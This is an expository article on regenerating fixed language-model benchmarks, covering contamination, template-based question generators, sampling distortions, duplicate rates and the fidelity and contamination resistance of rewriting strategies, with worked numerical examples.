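# Regenerating a fixed language-model benchmark: fresh questions, the same difficulty mix, and tests of score stability

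## What a benchmark score estimates and why fixed tests wear out

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions or tasks with known answers, plus a rule for marking. A question and its answer key form an item. An evaluator gives every item to the model, marks each answer right or wrong, and reports the accuracy, which is the fraction of items marked right. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, works this way, and so does HumanEval, where the model writes short programs and automatic tests check them. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning everyone uses the same items year after year. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a fixed benchmark as $D = (X, Y, S)$, where $X$ is the prompts, $Y$ the expected answers and $S$ the scoring function.

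Fixed items make comparison easy, since two laboratories can score two models years apart on identical questions. But a fixed test also wears out, because its items can end up in models' training data, often with their answers. This is called contamination, and it happens because developers train language models on text from the public web, where most benchmarks are posted. One remedy is to score models on fresh items generated by the same rules, with the same proportions of easy and hard items. Whether that works depends on what the score was supposed to measure.

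### The score as an estimate

People who test a model on GSM8K almost always want to know whether it can solve word problems of that kind, not just the particular ones in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalizes this by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The goal is to measure the model's expected accuracy over that whole population, and its accuracy on the test is an estimate from one sample.

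*New Report*, which presents a 2026 publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the chance variation in which questions were chosen for the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Regenerating a benchmark only makes sense for someone who cares about generalized accuracy, because it replaces the old questions.

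A test of 400 items in three difficulty bands will serve as a running example. Suppose a model solves 95% of all the easy items that could have been on the test, 75% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

| Difficulty band | Share of test | Items | Model solves | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 200 | 95% | 190 |
| Medium | 30% | 120 | 75% | 90 |
| Hard | 20% | 80 | 40% | 32 |
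| Whole test | 100% | 400 | 78% | 312 |

The expected score is 78%, or 312 of 400 items. On an actual draw the model would probably not get exactly 312 right, because some sets of items suit it better than others. If the evaluator drew many such tests and scored the same model on each, the scores would scatter around 78%. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from 78%.

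Fortunately one test is enough to estimate it. For independent items marked right or wrong, Miller gives the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of items. With $p = 0.78$ and $n = 400$ this comes to 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. (Holding the shares of easy and hard items fixed makes the true scatter a little smaller, so the simple formula is slightly cautious here.)

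A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which in the example runs from 73.9% to 82.1%. Over many draws, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the model's true expected accuracy, but an evaluator with a single interval can't tell whether it is one of them.

An eight-point interval is wide for a public leaderboard, where adjacent models often differ by a point or two. Larger tests narrow the interval slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many items. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, warns that a 2-point gap between two models is frequently within the noise even with a few thousand items.

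All of this assumes a fair sample. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists conditions under which the error rate on a test can stand in for the expected error rate. Two are that the test is large enough and that its data are independent of the model, so the model wasn't trained on them. Contamination violates the second condition, and adding more items doesn't fix it. The confidence interval around a contaminated score can be narrow and still be centered on the wrong value.

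### How contamination inflates a score

Contamination comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues call it exact when a test item appears word for word in the training data, and syntactic when it appears after a superficial change. In their example, the training data contains a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test contains the same request with an extra opening sentence telling the model that it is a helpful code assistant. They count this as contamination but note that others disagree, because recall is hard to separate from reasoning once the wording has changed.

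A model that has memorized an answer can reproduce it without solving the problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed this in a controlled experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Accuracy stayed near the baseline with 10 copies or fewer, then jumped to its maximum at around 100 copies.

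The researchers then made two altered versions of the test. One reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the correct answers. Accuracy fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero, because the contaminated models had memorized the test without learning any mathematics. The result is unusually easy to interpret because these models were too small to solve competition problems without memorizing them. A capable model that can both remember and reason would show a smaller drop in accuracy, and its cause would be less clear.

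*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) analyses results from a larger model, Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters, in versions that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items. Leakage of the test set raised scores on the original wording by about 19 percentage points relative to a paraphrase, after correction for the gap that a clean model also shows.

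More reassuringly, the same analysis ranked 47 publicly released models in nearly the same order on the original items as on the paraphrased ones, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. Most of these models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the finding may not hold for current ones. But it suggests that a fixed test can still rank models fairly well after its absolute scores have stopped meaning much. Contamination is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a model solves 78% or 60% of such problems than for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better.

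SWE-bench Verified is an example of a fixed benchmark that wore out. Developers widely used its 500 programming tasks, taken from public open-source projects, to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probing leading models from three developers for memorized material. All of them could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the task text, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. OpenAI compared this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, and stopped reporting the score.

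OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for instance because the tests rejected correct solutions. This defect is different from contamination, and new questions can have it as easily as old ones.

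Tests also wear out through saturation, even if no questions leak. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are within the noise. By their index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Regenerating the questions at the same difficulty can't fix this, because a model that solves 98% of the old items without leaked answers will solve about 98% of the new ones.

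### Templates, generators, seeds and forms

Chen and colleagues define a dynamic benchmark as a pair $(D, T)$, where $D$ is a dataset and $T$ is a transformation that changes it at each evaluation. Evaluation $t$ uses the dataset $D_t = T_t(D)$. The starting dataset may be empty, in which case the procedure creates every item. A fixed benchmark is the special case in which $T$ leaves $D$ unchanged.

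The simplest transformation fills in a template, which is a question with variable slots plus rules for filling them and computing the answer. The question might be "Ana buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c* pencils. How many are left?" The rules might let *a* and *b* range from 2 to 12, require *c* to be smaller than *a* × *b*, and set the answer to *a* × *b* − *c*. Filling the slots with 4, 6 and 5 produces one instance, whose answer is 19.

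A generator is a program that outputs instances with their correct answers, either from templates or by a more elaborate method. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) presents one for reasoning in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. Each instance is written as $x = G(\tau, \ell, p, c, s)$, where $\tau$ is one of twelve tasks, $\ell$ is one of fifteen levels of structural complexity, and $p$ and $c$ are settings for how arguments outrank one another. The seed, $s$, is a number that fixes all the program's random choices, so the same seed and version of the code give the same instance again. The 50 generators of *Reasoning Core* (2026) work similarly, taking a seed and difficulty settings and returning a prompt, a reference answer and a scoring function.

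A form is the complete set of items drawn for one evaluation, and regeneration means producing a new form. Deveci and colleagues froze one form of 1,440 instances so that everyone could compare models on the same items, and they released the generators so that anyone could draw more instances.

A generator also makes Miller's super-population less hypothetical. The items a given program can output, each with its probability of appearing, are a definite population, unlike all possible grade-school word problems, which nobody can list. A test form really is a random sample from that population. But the score generalizes only to what the program can produce, which may be much narrower than "grade-school mathematics".

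### Two other ways to keep a test fresh

Some benchmarks rely on newly published questions. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting problems from programming-contest sites, and LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as the past year's mathematics competitions. In principle, a model's training data can't include questions published after the data was collected, but Chen and colleagues point out that competitions reuse old problems and that people must continually collect new ones. This approach also gives no control over difficulty, so if this year's contests are harder than last year's, scores fall even when the models are equally capable.

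The other approach is to hide the test. GLUE, an older suite of language tasks, withheld the answers and handled the scoring centrally. NIST (2026) announced a programme that goes further by running volunteered models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment. This approach works as long as the test stays secret, but outsiders have to trust items they can't read. That is a lot to ask, given the problems OpenAI's reviewers found when they could read the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

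Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, keep a private bank of more than 220,000 exam questions and draw 1,000 unseen ones for each evaluation, with quotas for academic discipline and question type. This is not regeneration in the sense used here, because the questions exist before the draw, but it shares the problem that different models face different questions. Zhang and colleagues consider absolute scores unreliable for comparison under those conditions and also report each model's score relative to a top model's.

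Regeneration differs from both in that the rules can be public before the next form is generated. The evaluator also controls what goes into that form. However, a developer can train a model on output from the same public rules, and the model may then get good at that particular generator's questions.

### What a changed score could mean

Suppose the model from the running example scored 78% on the old form and scores 74% on a new one, 296 right answers instead of 312. Memorization of the old items could explain the four-point drop, but there are two other possible explanations to rule out first.

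One is that the new form is harder. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran its generator of combinatorial puzzles with harder settings and kept only items that at least one leading model failed, which lowered average accuracy among leading models from 80.5% to 42.0%. That increase in difficulty was deliberate, but it can also happen by accident. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the right ending for a passage, lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points because the paraphrased items were harder. In the running example, even a smaller shift, from 200 easy and 80 hard items to 172 easy and 108 hard, lowers the expected score to about 74% with no change in the model.

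The other explanation is chance. Even if two forms of a test have the same shares of easy and hard items, a model would seldom get the same score on both. So before interpreting the result, anyone who regenerates a test needs to check whether the new form is as hard as the old one and whether the score changed by more than chance alone would produce.

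## Drawing new questions from the same rules

People wrote GSM8K's questions one at a time, and the benchmark comes with no rules for generating more, so anyone who wants fresh questions has to work out the rules first. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 questions picked at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set, turning each into a template.

### Turning a question into a template

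In one of those questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

The annotator first marks the variables, which here are the name, the relative, the three toy counts and the total. The rest of the wording stays fixed. Each variable then gets a set of allowed values. Sophie can become any name on a list chosen to fit the pronoun "she" in the fixed text, and the nephew can become a cousin or a brother. Each toy count runs from 5 to 99, the total from 100 to 499, and the answer from 85 to 199.

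Ranges alone would allow nonsense. With 90 toys of each kind and a total of 100, the tube would hold −170 balls. So the template also needs conditions, in this case that the three counts plus the answer equal the total. Many other templates need a divisibility condition, because grade-school answers should be whole numbers. Finally, the annotator writes the answer as a formula, with a worked solution whose numbers are slots too. Two instances might look like this:

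| | Original | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and relative | Sophie, nephew | Maya, cousin | Lucy, brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 12 | 88 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 47 | 63 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 30 | 95 |
| Total | 62 | 209 | 433 |
| Bouncy balls | 62 − 48 = 14 | 209 − 89 = 120 | 433 − 246 = 187 |

Mistakes are easy to make in this work, so Mirzadeh and colleagues ran several checks. One program looked for original values left in the template, since a stray "31" would make the question not match its answer key. Another check put the original values back in and confirmed that they met the conditions and gave the original answer. This catches most wrong formulas, but one that multiplies where it should add still passes if the original values were 2 and 2. People then read 10 random instances of every template, 1,000 in all. After scoring the models, the researchers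 also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

These checks find broken questions but don't establish that the new questions resemble the old one. In the template as printed, Sophie's total of 62 and answer of 14 lie outside the ranges, and the smallest possible answer is 85. The original question can't come up again, which helps avoid contamination, but every replacement involves bigger numbers. Whether the bigger numbers help explain the lower scores many models got on the new questions is disputed.

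Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 instances from each template and arranged the 5,000 questions into 50 forms of 100, with one instance of every template in each form. This is better than drawing each form's 100 questions at random, which could put three versions of Sophie's problem in one form and none in another.

### Building the structure first

A template fixes the solution steps because a person wrote the solution in advance. To vary the steps too, a generator must be able to compute the answer to any problem it builds. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents such a generator for defeasible reasoning, in which new facts can overturn a conclusion. ArgGYM also tests this kind of reasoning.

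DeReLab begins with a graph. Its nodes stand for things and properties, and its arrows stand for statements such as "cubic objects generally do not roll". The evaluator controls the graph through settings. For problems built on a chain of general rules, the easy and hard versions differ like this:

| Setting | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the chain | 5–10 | 10–20 |
| Objects | 2–3 | 4–6 |
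| Irrelevant attributes | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The irrelevant attributes are distractors, true facts about an object that have no bearing on the question. Other problems arrange kinds of things in a tree, and a branching setting controls how many subkinds each kind has. With one preset, the expected tree size is 7 nodes on easy and 46 on hard. Another setting controls how the generator inserts exceptions.

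The words come last. The program labels the things with invented names, such as Kitylu and Atool, and uses sentence templates to turn each arrow into English. A small problem in this style could begin:

> A Zibber is a kind of Kitylu. A Kitylu is a kind of Atool, and so is a Deraw. Atools can float. Can a Zibber float?

The answer is yes, since Zibbers inherit the property from Atools. The program then reveals more facts one at a time and repeats the question after each. "Kitylus cannot float" changes the answer to no. "Deraws cannot float" does not change it, because Deraws are on a different branch. "Zibbers can float" changes the answer back to yes.

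A part of the program called the path resolver derives these answers. It first trims the graph to the nodes that lie on a path from the subject (Zibber) to the property (floating), which removes the Deraws. It then settles each remaining node before any node that depends on it. A fact stated directly about the subject overrides everything inherited. Without such a fact, the resolver collects the inherited evidence for and against. If the evidence conflicts, the fact about the more specific kind takes precedence, so a fact about Kitylus overrides one about Atools. If neither kind is a subkind of the other, the answer is "unknown".

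These rules come from a theory of inheritance that John Horty and colleagues published in 1990, and an answer counts as correct if it agrees with that theory. Most of the rules are common sense, but a person might reasonably resolve a tie some other way. Sadhu and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of human subjects.

DRE-Bench, a set of puzzles on colored grids, more explicitly separates generating a question from computing its answer. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators write two functions for each task. The generator takes a seed and a difficulty variable, such as how many squares a shape has to move (from 1 to 30), and draws the input grid. The solver applies the hidden rule to that grid to compute the output.

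Yang and colleagues say that this makes every answer 100% correct, which is true only if the solver has no bugs. Errors in a handwritten test tend to be scattered. One bug in a solver can put the same error into every form, but fixing the bug corrects them all at once.

### Three degrees of novelty

Maya's and Lucy's questions put new values into an old template, so a model that has memorized the answer "14" fails on them. The small contaminated models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment failed in this way when the numbers changed.

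But a model can also memorize the method, which is to add the three counts and subtract the sum from the total, and this method works on every instance the template can produce. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) calls changes like those in GSM-Symbolic "simple perturbations" because the original solution steps still work. Its harder set modifies competition problems so that those steps no longer work. *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark built from 40 generators of math problems, deliberately restricts training data to a single template so that the model learns one narrow strategy, then tests whether the model can go beyond it.

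It's debatable how bad this is, since knowing the method for a type of word problem is a large part of what a math test should reward. The worry is that a model may know the method only for questions worded like Sophie's.

In a small experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 instances of 50 templates, each made harder by one added clause. The model improved slightly on other templates with one added clause but got worse on templates with two. So practice on some templates gave little general skill. The experiment does not show how much a model gains on the same templates it trained on, which is what matters most when the templates are public.

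Giving a question a new structure under the same rules is a bigger change. Another GSM-Symbolic question concerns a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A harder version lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, which makes the cost $24. An even harder version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes the cost $18. The rules of arithmetic are the same in all three versions, but a model that repeats the memorized two-part calculation will answer $31 every time. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote these longer versions as new templates, while DeReLab produces new structures automatically.

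Even when questions have a new structure, a model can still rely on a shortcut that works on everything the generator produces. For example, one of DeReLab's modes presents exceptions in order from general to specific. A model could do well in that mode by using the latest relevant fact, without checking which kind is more specific. DeReLab therefore also has a mode that shuffles the order.

Drawing new values can accidentally change a problem's structure. If the phone template drew a call of 8 minutes, the second price would never apply and the problem would shrink to one multiplication. An evaluator who wants only new values needs to require that every call last longer than 10 minutes. *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering templates, deliberately allows the sampled values to change which equation governs the problem. In some of its templates, a variable with two possible values decided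 whether the question asked for the maximum load on a rod or for how far the rod would stretch. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, wanted variations that all shared one solution, so they split such templates in two.

The most radical option is to change the rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) alters arithmetic and gives the model examples from which to infer the new rules. Standard arithmetic gives the wrong answer on most of the problems, yet even the strongest models tested kept using it. Changing the rules prevents a model from relying on memorized answers or methods, at least until the altered rules also appear in training data. But it also changes what the test measures. A model could be excellent at ordinary arithmetic and slow to learn new rules, so its score on altered arithmetic can't replace its score on GSM8K.

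Using invented names is a milder way to keep models from relying on memorized facts, but it too may affect difficulty. Sadhu and colleagues gave seven models the same problems with real objects in place of the invented ones. On two of the three problem types, the differences were small or went in both directions. On tree-shaped problems, all seven models did better with real names, by between 2 and 24 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that names make no reliable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the tree results. Anyone who replaces real names with invented ones in an existing benchmark should check whether the questions got harder.

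### How conditions distort the draw

The simplest way to satisfy a template's conditions is to draw a value for every slot, check the conditions, and start again if they fail. This is called rejection sampling, and *EngTrace* uses it to redraw parameters until the scenario is physically possible. If the original draws are uniform, every valid combination is equally likely, but the values of each individual slot usually are not.

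Suppose a question shares *n* sweets equally among *k* children, with *n* from 1 to 12 and *k* from 2 to 6, and *n* must be divisible by *k*. Of the 60 possible pairs, 17 are valid:

| Children (*k*) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid values of *n* | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Share before the condition | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share after the condition | 35% | 24% | 18% | 12% | 12% |

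Halving is now three times as common as dividing by 6, though nobody asked for that. In general, if $q(k)$ is the probability of drawing $k$ and $a(k)$ is the probability that a draw with that $k$ passes the conditions, then

$$P(k \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q(k)\,a(k)}{\sum_j q(j)\,a(j)}.$$

Small divisors divide more numbers, so they pass more often.

Real templates can be much more lopsided. Mondorf and colleagues print a GSM-Symbolic template about a cook who peels some number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches. The peeling rate runs from 4 to 15, the batch size from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, and the total from 60 to 200 in steps of 10. The total must be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size, so only 131 of the 1,260 combinations qualify.

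Every total is a multiple of 10, so peeling rates of 5 and 10 always divide it, and these two rates account for 41% of the valid combinations. Rates of 11 and 13 never appear, because they divide only the totals 110 and 130, and no permitted batch size divides either total.

An evaluator could also fill the slots in a different order, by first picking one of the ten usable peeling rates with equal probability and then picking a total and batch size that fit. That follows the same ranges and conditions but gives a different mix:

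| Peeling rate | Uniform, no conditions | Rejection sampling | Rate picked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 17% | 41% | 20% |
| 4, 6, 8, 12 or 15 | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 7, 9 or 14 | 25% | 8% | 30% |
| 11 or 13 | 17% | 0% | 0% |

For people, dividing by 5 or 10 is easier than dividing by 7 or 14, and some values can also be harder for models. Mondorf and colleagues searched templates for the variations most likely to make a given model fail, and the resulting drops in score were up to five times as large as with random sampling. They tested fairly old open models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and their search could change names and objects as well as numbers, so the effect may differ in size for current models or for this template. Still, two evaluators who both follow the published ranges and conditions could end up with tests of different difficulty, so the order of the draw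 should be published as part of the rules.

The program can avoid rejection by constructing valid values directly. For the sweets, it can draw the number of children and the number of sweets each child gets, then multiply the two. Every draw is then valid and *k* stays uniform, but *n* does not. The same trade-off appears in Sophie's template if the program draws the three toy counts and the answer and adds them up. The sum always lands within the permitted range for the total, and the counts and the answer are uniform, but about nine in ten totals fall between 200 and 400, compared with half if totals were uniform. When a condition ties slots together, some slot usually ends up uneven, and it makes sense for the designer to choose one that has little effect on difficulty.

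This distortion matters when comparing new questions with the handwritten originals and when someone changes the code. Adding a few more totals to the cook's template, for example, would shift the share of every peeling rate. Two forms drawn by the same code have the same distortion, so it has little effect on comparisons between them.

### Duplicates and small templates

Conditions also reduce the number of different questions a template can produce. The cook's template allows 2,096 sets of numbers: 131 valid combinations of rate, batch size and total, each with 16 possible cooking times. Sophie's template allows about 98.6 million sets, and the sweets template allows only 17.

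If a template has $N$ equally likely instances and the evaluator draws $M$ of them, the probability that at least two are the same is approximately

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M(M-1)}{2N}\right).$$

This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula as an upper limit for its generator of programming problems. The true probability is slightly higher than the formula's result, but the approximation is good when $M$ is much smaller than $N$. The formula gives 44% for 50 draws from the cook's template and about 1 in 80,000 for 50 draws from Sophie's.

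These counts ignore names and foods. Two questions with the same numbers but different cooks have the same answer, and a model that has memorized one may well recognize the other. A program that compares text would treat them as different, but counting them as duplicates is safer.

Repeating a question within one version of a benchmark wastes an item, but repeating it across versions is worse because the earlier version may already be in training data. Chen and colleagues propose measuring repeats across versions with the collision rate, the average share of items that two independently generated versions have in common. They also suggest counting how many new versions it takes, on average, before every item of an existing version has reappeared.

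Even when the collision rate between two forms is low, a new form can repeat many items from earlier ones. Suppose a form has one instance from each of 100 templates, of which 90 have millions of possible instances and 10 have only 20 each. Two forms will share half an item on average, a collision rate of 0.5%. But after 50 forms have been published, any particular instance of a small template has already appeared with probability $1 - (19/20)^{50}$, or 92%, so a new form would contain about nine old items out of 100. The share of a new form that has appeared in any earlier one is therefore a better figure to report.

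An evaluator can avoid repeats by keeping a list of published instances and rejecting any that are drawn again. For Sophie's template, this would rarely reject anything. For a template with 20 instances, it works until they run out, but the evaluator has fewer values to choose from with each new form. Later forms will be left with the hard divisors if the early ones used up the easy ones.

Widening the ranges creates more instances but can make them harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen theirs because many values failed the conditions and they needed 50 instances of every template. Their new questions have more three-digit answers and fewer one- or two-digit answers than GSM8K's test questions. If a template allows very few instances, it may be better to add a variable that has little effect on difficulty, or to replace the template.

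## Rewriting questions that have no generating rules

GSM8K questions are fairly easy to turn into templates because each one has numbers to change and a formula for the answer. A question about ethics or the causes of a war has neither, and many fixed benchmarks consist mostly of such questions. To update these benchmarks, evaluators usually have a language model reword the questions or write new ones based on them.

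### Keeping the meaning or changing it

One question in ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, asks which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans, and the correct answer is that the Sun influences the formation of waves. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this question to illustrate 20 kinds of update in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* One update replaces words with synonyms, such as "outlines the impact" for "describes the effect", and keeps the meaning and the answer the same. Another changes the meaning by asking about the Moon's role in ocean tides, so the correct answer becomes that the Moon's gravity influences them.

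An update that preserves a question's meaning can keep the old answer key, which saves work but leaves a memorized answer correct. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that a paraphrase or a fragment of a solution in the training data can point a model to the answer even if the exact question never appeared there. If the update changes the meaning, the memorized answer is usually wrong, but the question needs a new key, which normally comes from the same language model that wrote the question. CoreEval, a method that *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes, makes a smaller change by replacing outdated facts with current ones.

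Updates can also change a question's meaning by accident. A method called MPA rewords the question, adds background, rewords and shuffles the choices, and adds wrong ones. For the Sun question, it added the "wrong" choice that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity, which is true because evaporation makes surface water saltier. MPA also narrowed a question about the voting age to the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

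### Rewriting programming problems

*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes the story around a programming problem but keeps the algorithm. One of its examples starts from a request to split a comma- or space-separated string of words into a list.

A language model first proposes real-world settings such as banking, healthcare or recommendation systems. The program picks one at random, works out the input types from the original tests, and asks the model what each input could stand for in that setting. In this example, the string becomes a social-media post. The model rewrites the whole problem so that the developer of a recommendation system needs to break users' posts into single words. The original solution and tests stay the same.

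Because the rewrite changes neither the solution nor the tests, running the solution against the tests can't reveal a bad rewrite. DyCodeEval asks a language model whether the original and rewritten descriptions mean the same thing, and whether the original solution solves the rewritten problem. It keeps the rewrite only if both answers are yes, and otherwise tries again.

Researchers found that 95% of the problems they sampled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrites were consistent with the originals, compared with 83% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the 95% rate, a new version of HumanEval, which has 164 problems, would contain about eight faulty ones. In a separate check of 60 pairs of problems, two graduate students initially disagreed about three. This gives a 95% agreement rate, which doesn't measure how many of the problems were sound.

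To test resistance to memorization, the researchers fine-tuned small models on the original problems. Fine-tuning raised the chance that Llama-3.2-3B solved an original problem at least once in three attempts from 35% to 88%. When each attempt used a different rewritten version, fine-tuning lowered the chance from 31% to 24%. The memorized solutions would still have passed the tests, but the model apparently failed to match them to the rewritten problems, though a more capable model might succeed.

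Models without this extra training also did somewhat worse on the rewritten problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 72% to 64% by the same measure. Earlier contamination or wordier problems could explain the drop. Chen, Pusarla and Ray acknowledge that some of their rewrites contain confusing extra information.

They also generated ten complete forms and found that the variance in scores was minimal compared with the mean. This is encouraging, but for a model that averages 60%, a standard deviation of 2 points would be small compared with the mean and still at least as large as the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. All ten forms also shared the same underlying problems, so the experiment can't show how much scores would vary with different problems.

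Another approach is to alter the code a model has to read. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* reports that all ten models tested did significantly worse after such changes, and that some rankings changed greatly. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects with newer models working as agents, which search a codebase and fix a bug over many steps. They used 14 kinds of rewrite, such as renaming variables or swapping the two branches of a condition. Nearly 43,000 tests from three software projects gave the same results before and after each kind of rewrite.

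An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on the variants, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop.

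Two of the rewrites can insert unused code containing words from the bug report, which clutters the agent's search results and makes the bug harder to find. A rewrite that preserves a program's behavior can therefore still make the task harder.

### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues compare a model's results on two versions of a benchmark item by item because, they argue, a model can get the same score on both while solving different questions. Researchers had often judged an update by accuracy alone and considered it effective if a contaminated model's score fell or returned to the level of a clean model.

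Let $D$ be the original benchmark and $D^S$ the version that update strategy $S$ produces. $M$ is a clean model, and $M^D$ is the same model after training on $D$. $R(M, D)$ is the list of the model's results, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. $H$ is the share of positions at which two such lists differ, known as the normalized Hamming distance. Then

$$\text{Fidelity}(S) = 1 - H\big(R(M,D),\, R(M,D^S)\big)$$

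$$\text{Resistance}(S) = 1 - H\big(R(M,D^S),\, R(M^D,D^S)\big)$$

Fidelity is the share of items on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the update. Contamination resistance is the share of updated items on which training on the original benchmark makes no difference. A five-item example shows how to compute both:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
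|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Clean model, updated items | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, updated items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The clean model's accuracy is 60% on both versions, but its results differ on items 3 and 4, so fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6. Contamination changes the result only on updated item 3, so resistance is 4/5, or 0.8.

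### Twenty strategies on ten models

To measure these quantities, Sun and colleagues needed models that had not been trained on the benchmarks. They ran three contamination detectors on 14 candidates and kept the ten models, of 3 to 34 billion parameters, that passed all three. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, MMLU (academic knowledge), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places).

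They then contaminated every model with every benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated training examples and trained the model for one pass over the mixture. For intensive contamination, they trained it for three passes over the benchmark alone. The model saw each item three times in both cases.

Sixteen of the 20 strategies preserved the meaning, at least in intention. The other four had GPT-4o write new questions with new keys, and the researchers tried these only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Here are some of the MMLU results, averaged over the ten models:

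| Update | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Shuffled choices | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question applying concepts | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
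| New question testing analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| New question testing recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Small edits did almost nothing to counter contamination. MPA helped a little, but it changed the clean models' results on nearly a third of the items. The best new questions had a resistance of about 0.97, but their fidelity was also low. On GSM8K, where the rewordings were supposed to keep the answers, no strategy raised resistance to mild contamination above 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the original.

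None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies was significantly more resistant than the unmodified test on all five benchmarks. Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing strategy achieves both high fidelity and high resistance.

RepliQA looks like an exception because translation into Chinese scored about 0.96 on both fidelity and resistance, though the fidelity score tells us very little. A clean model can't have learned facts about invented people, so it gets nearly every question wrong in either language, and its two sets of results agree almost perfectly. The resistance score is informative, because models that had learned the English answers mostly couldn't use them in Chinese.

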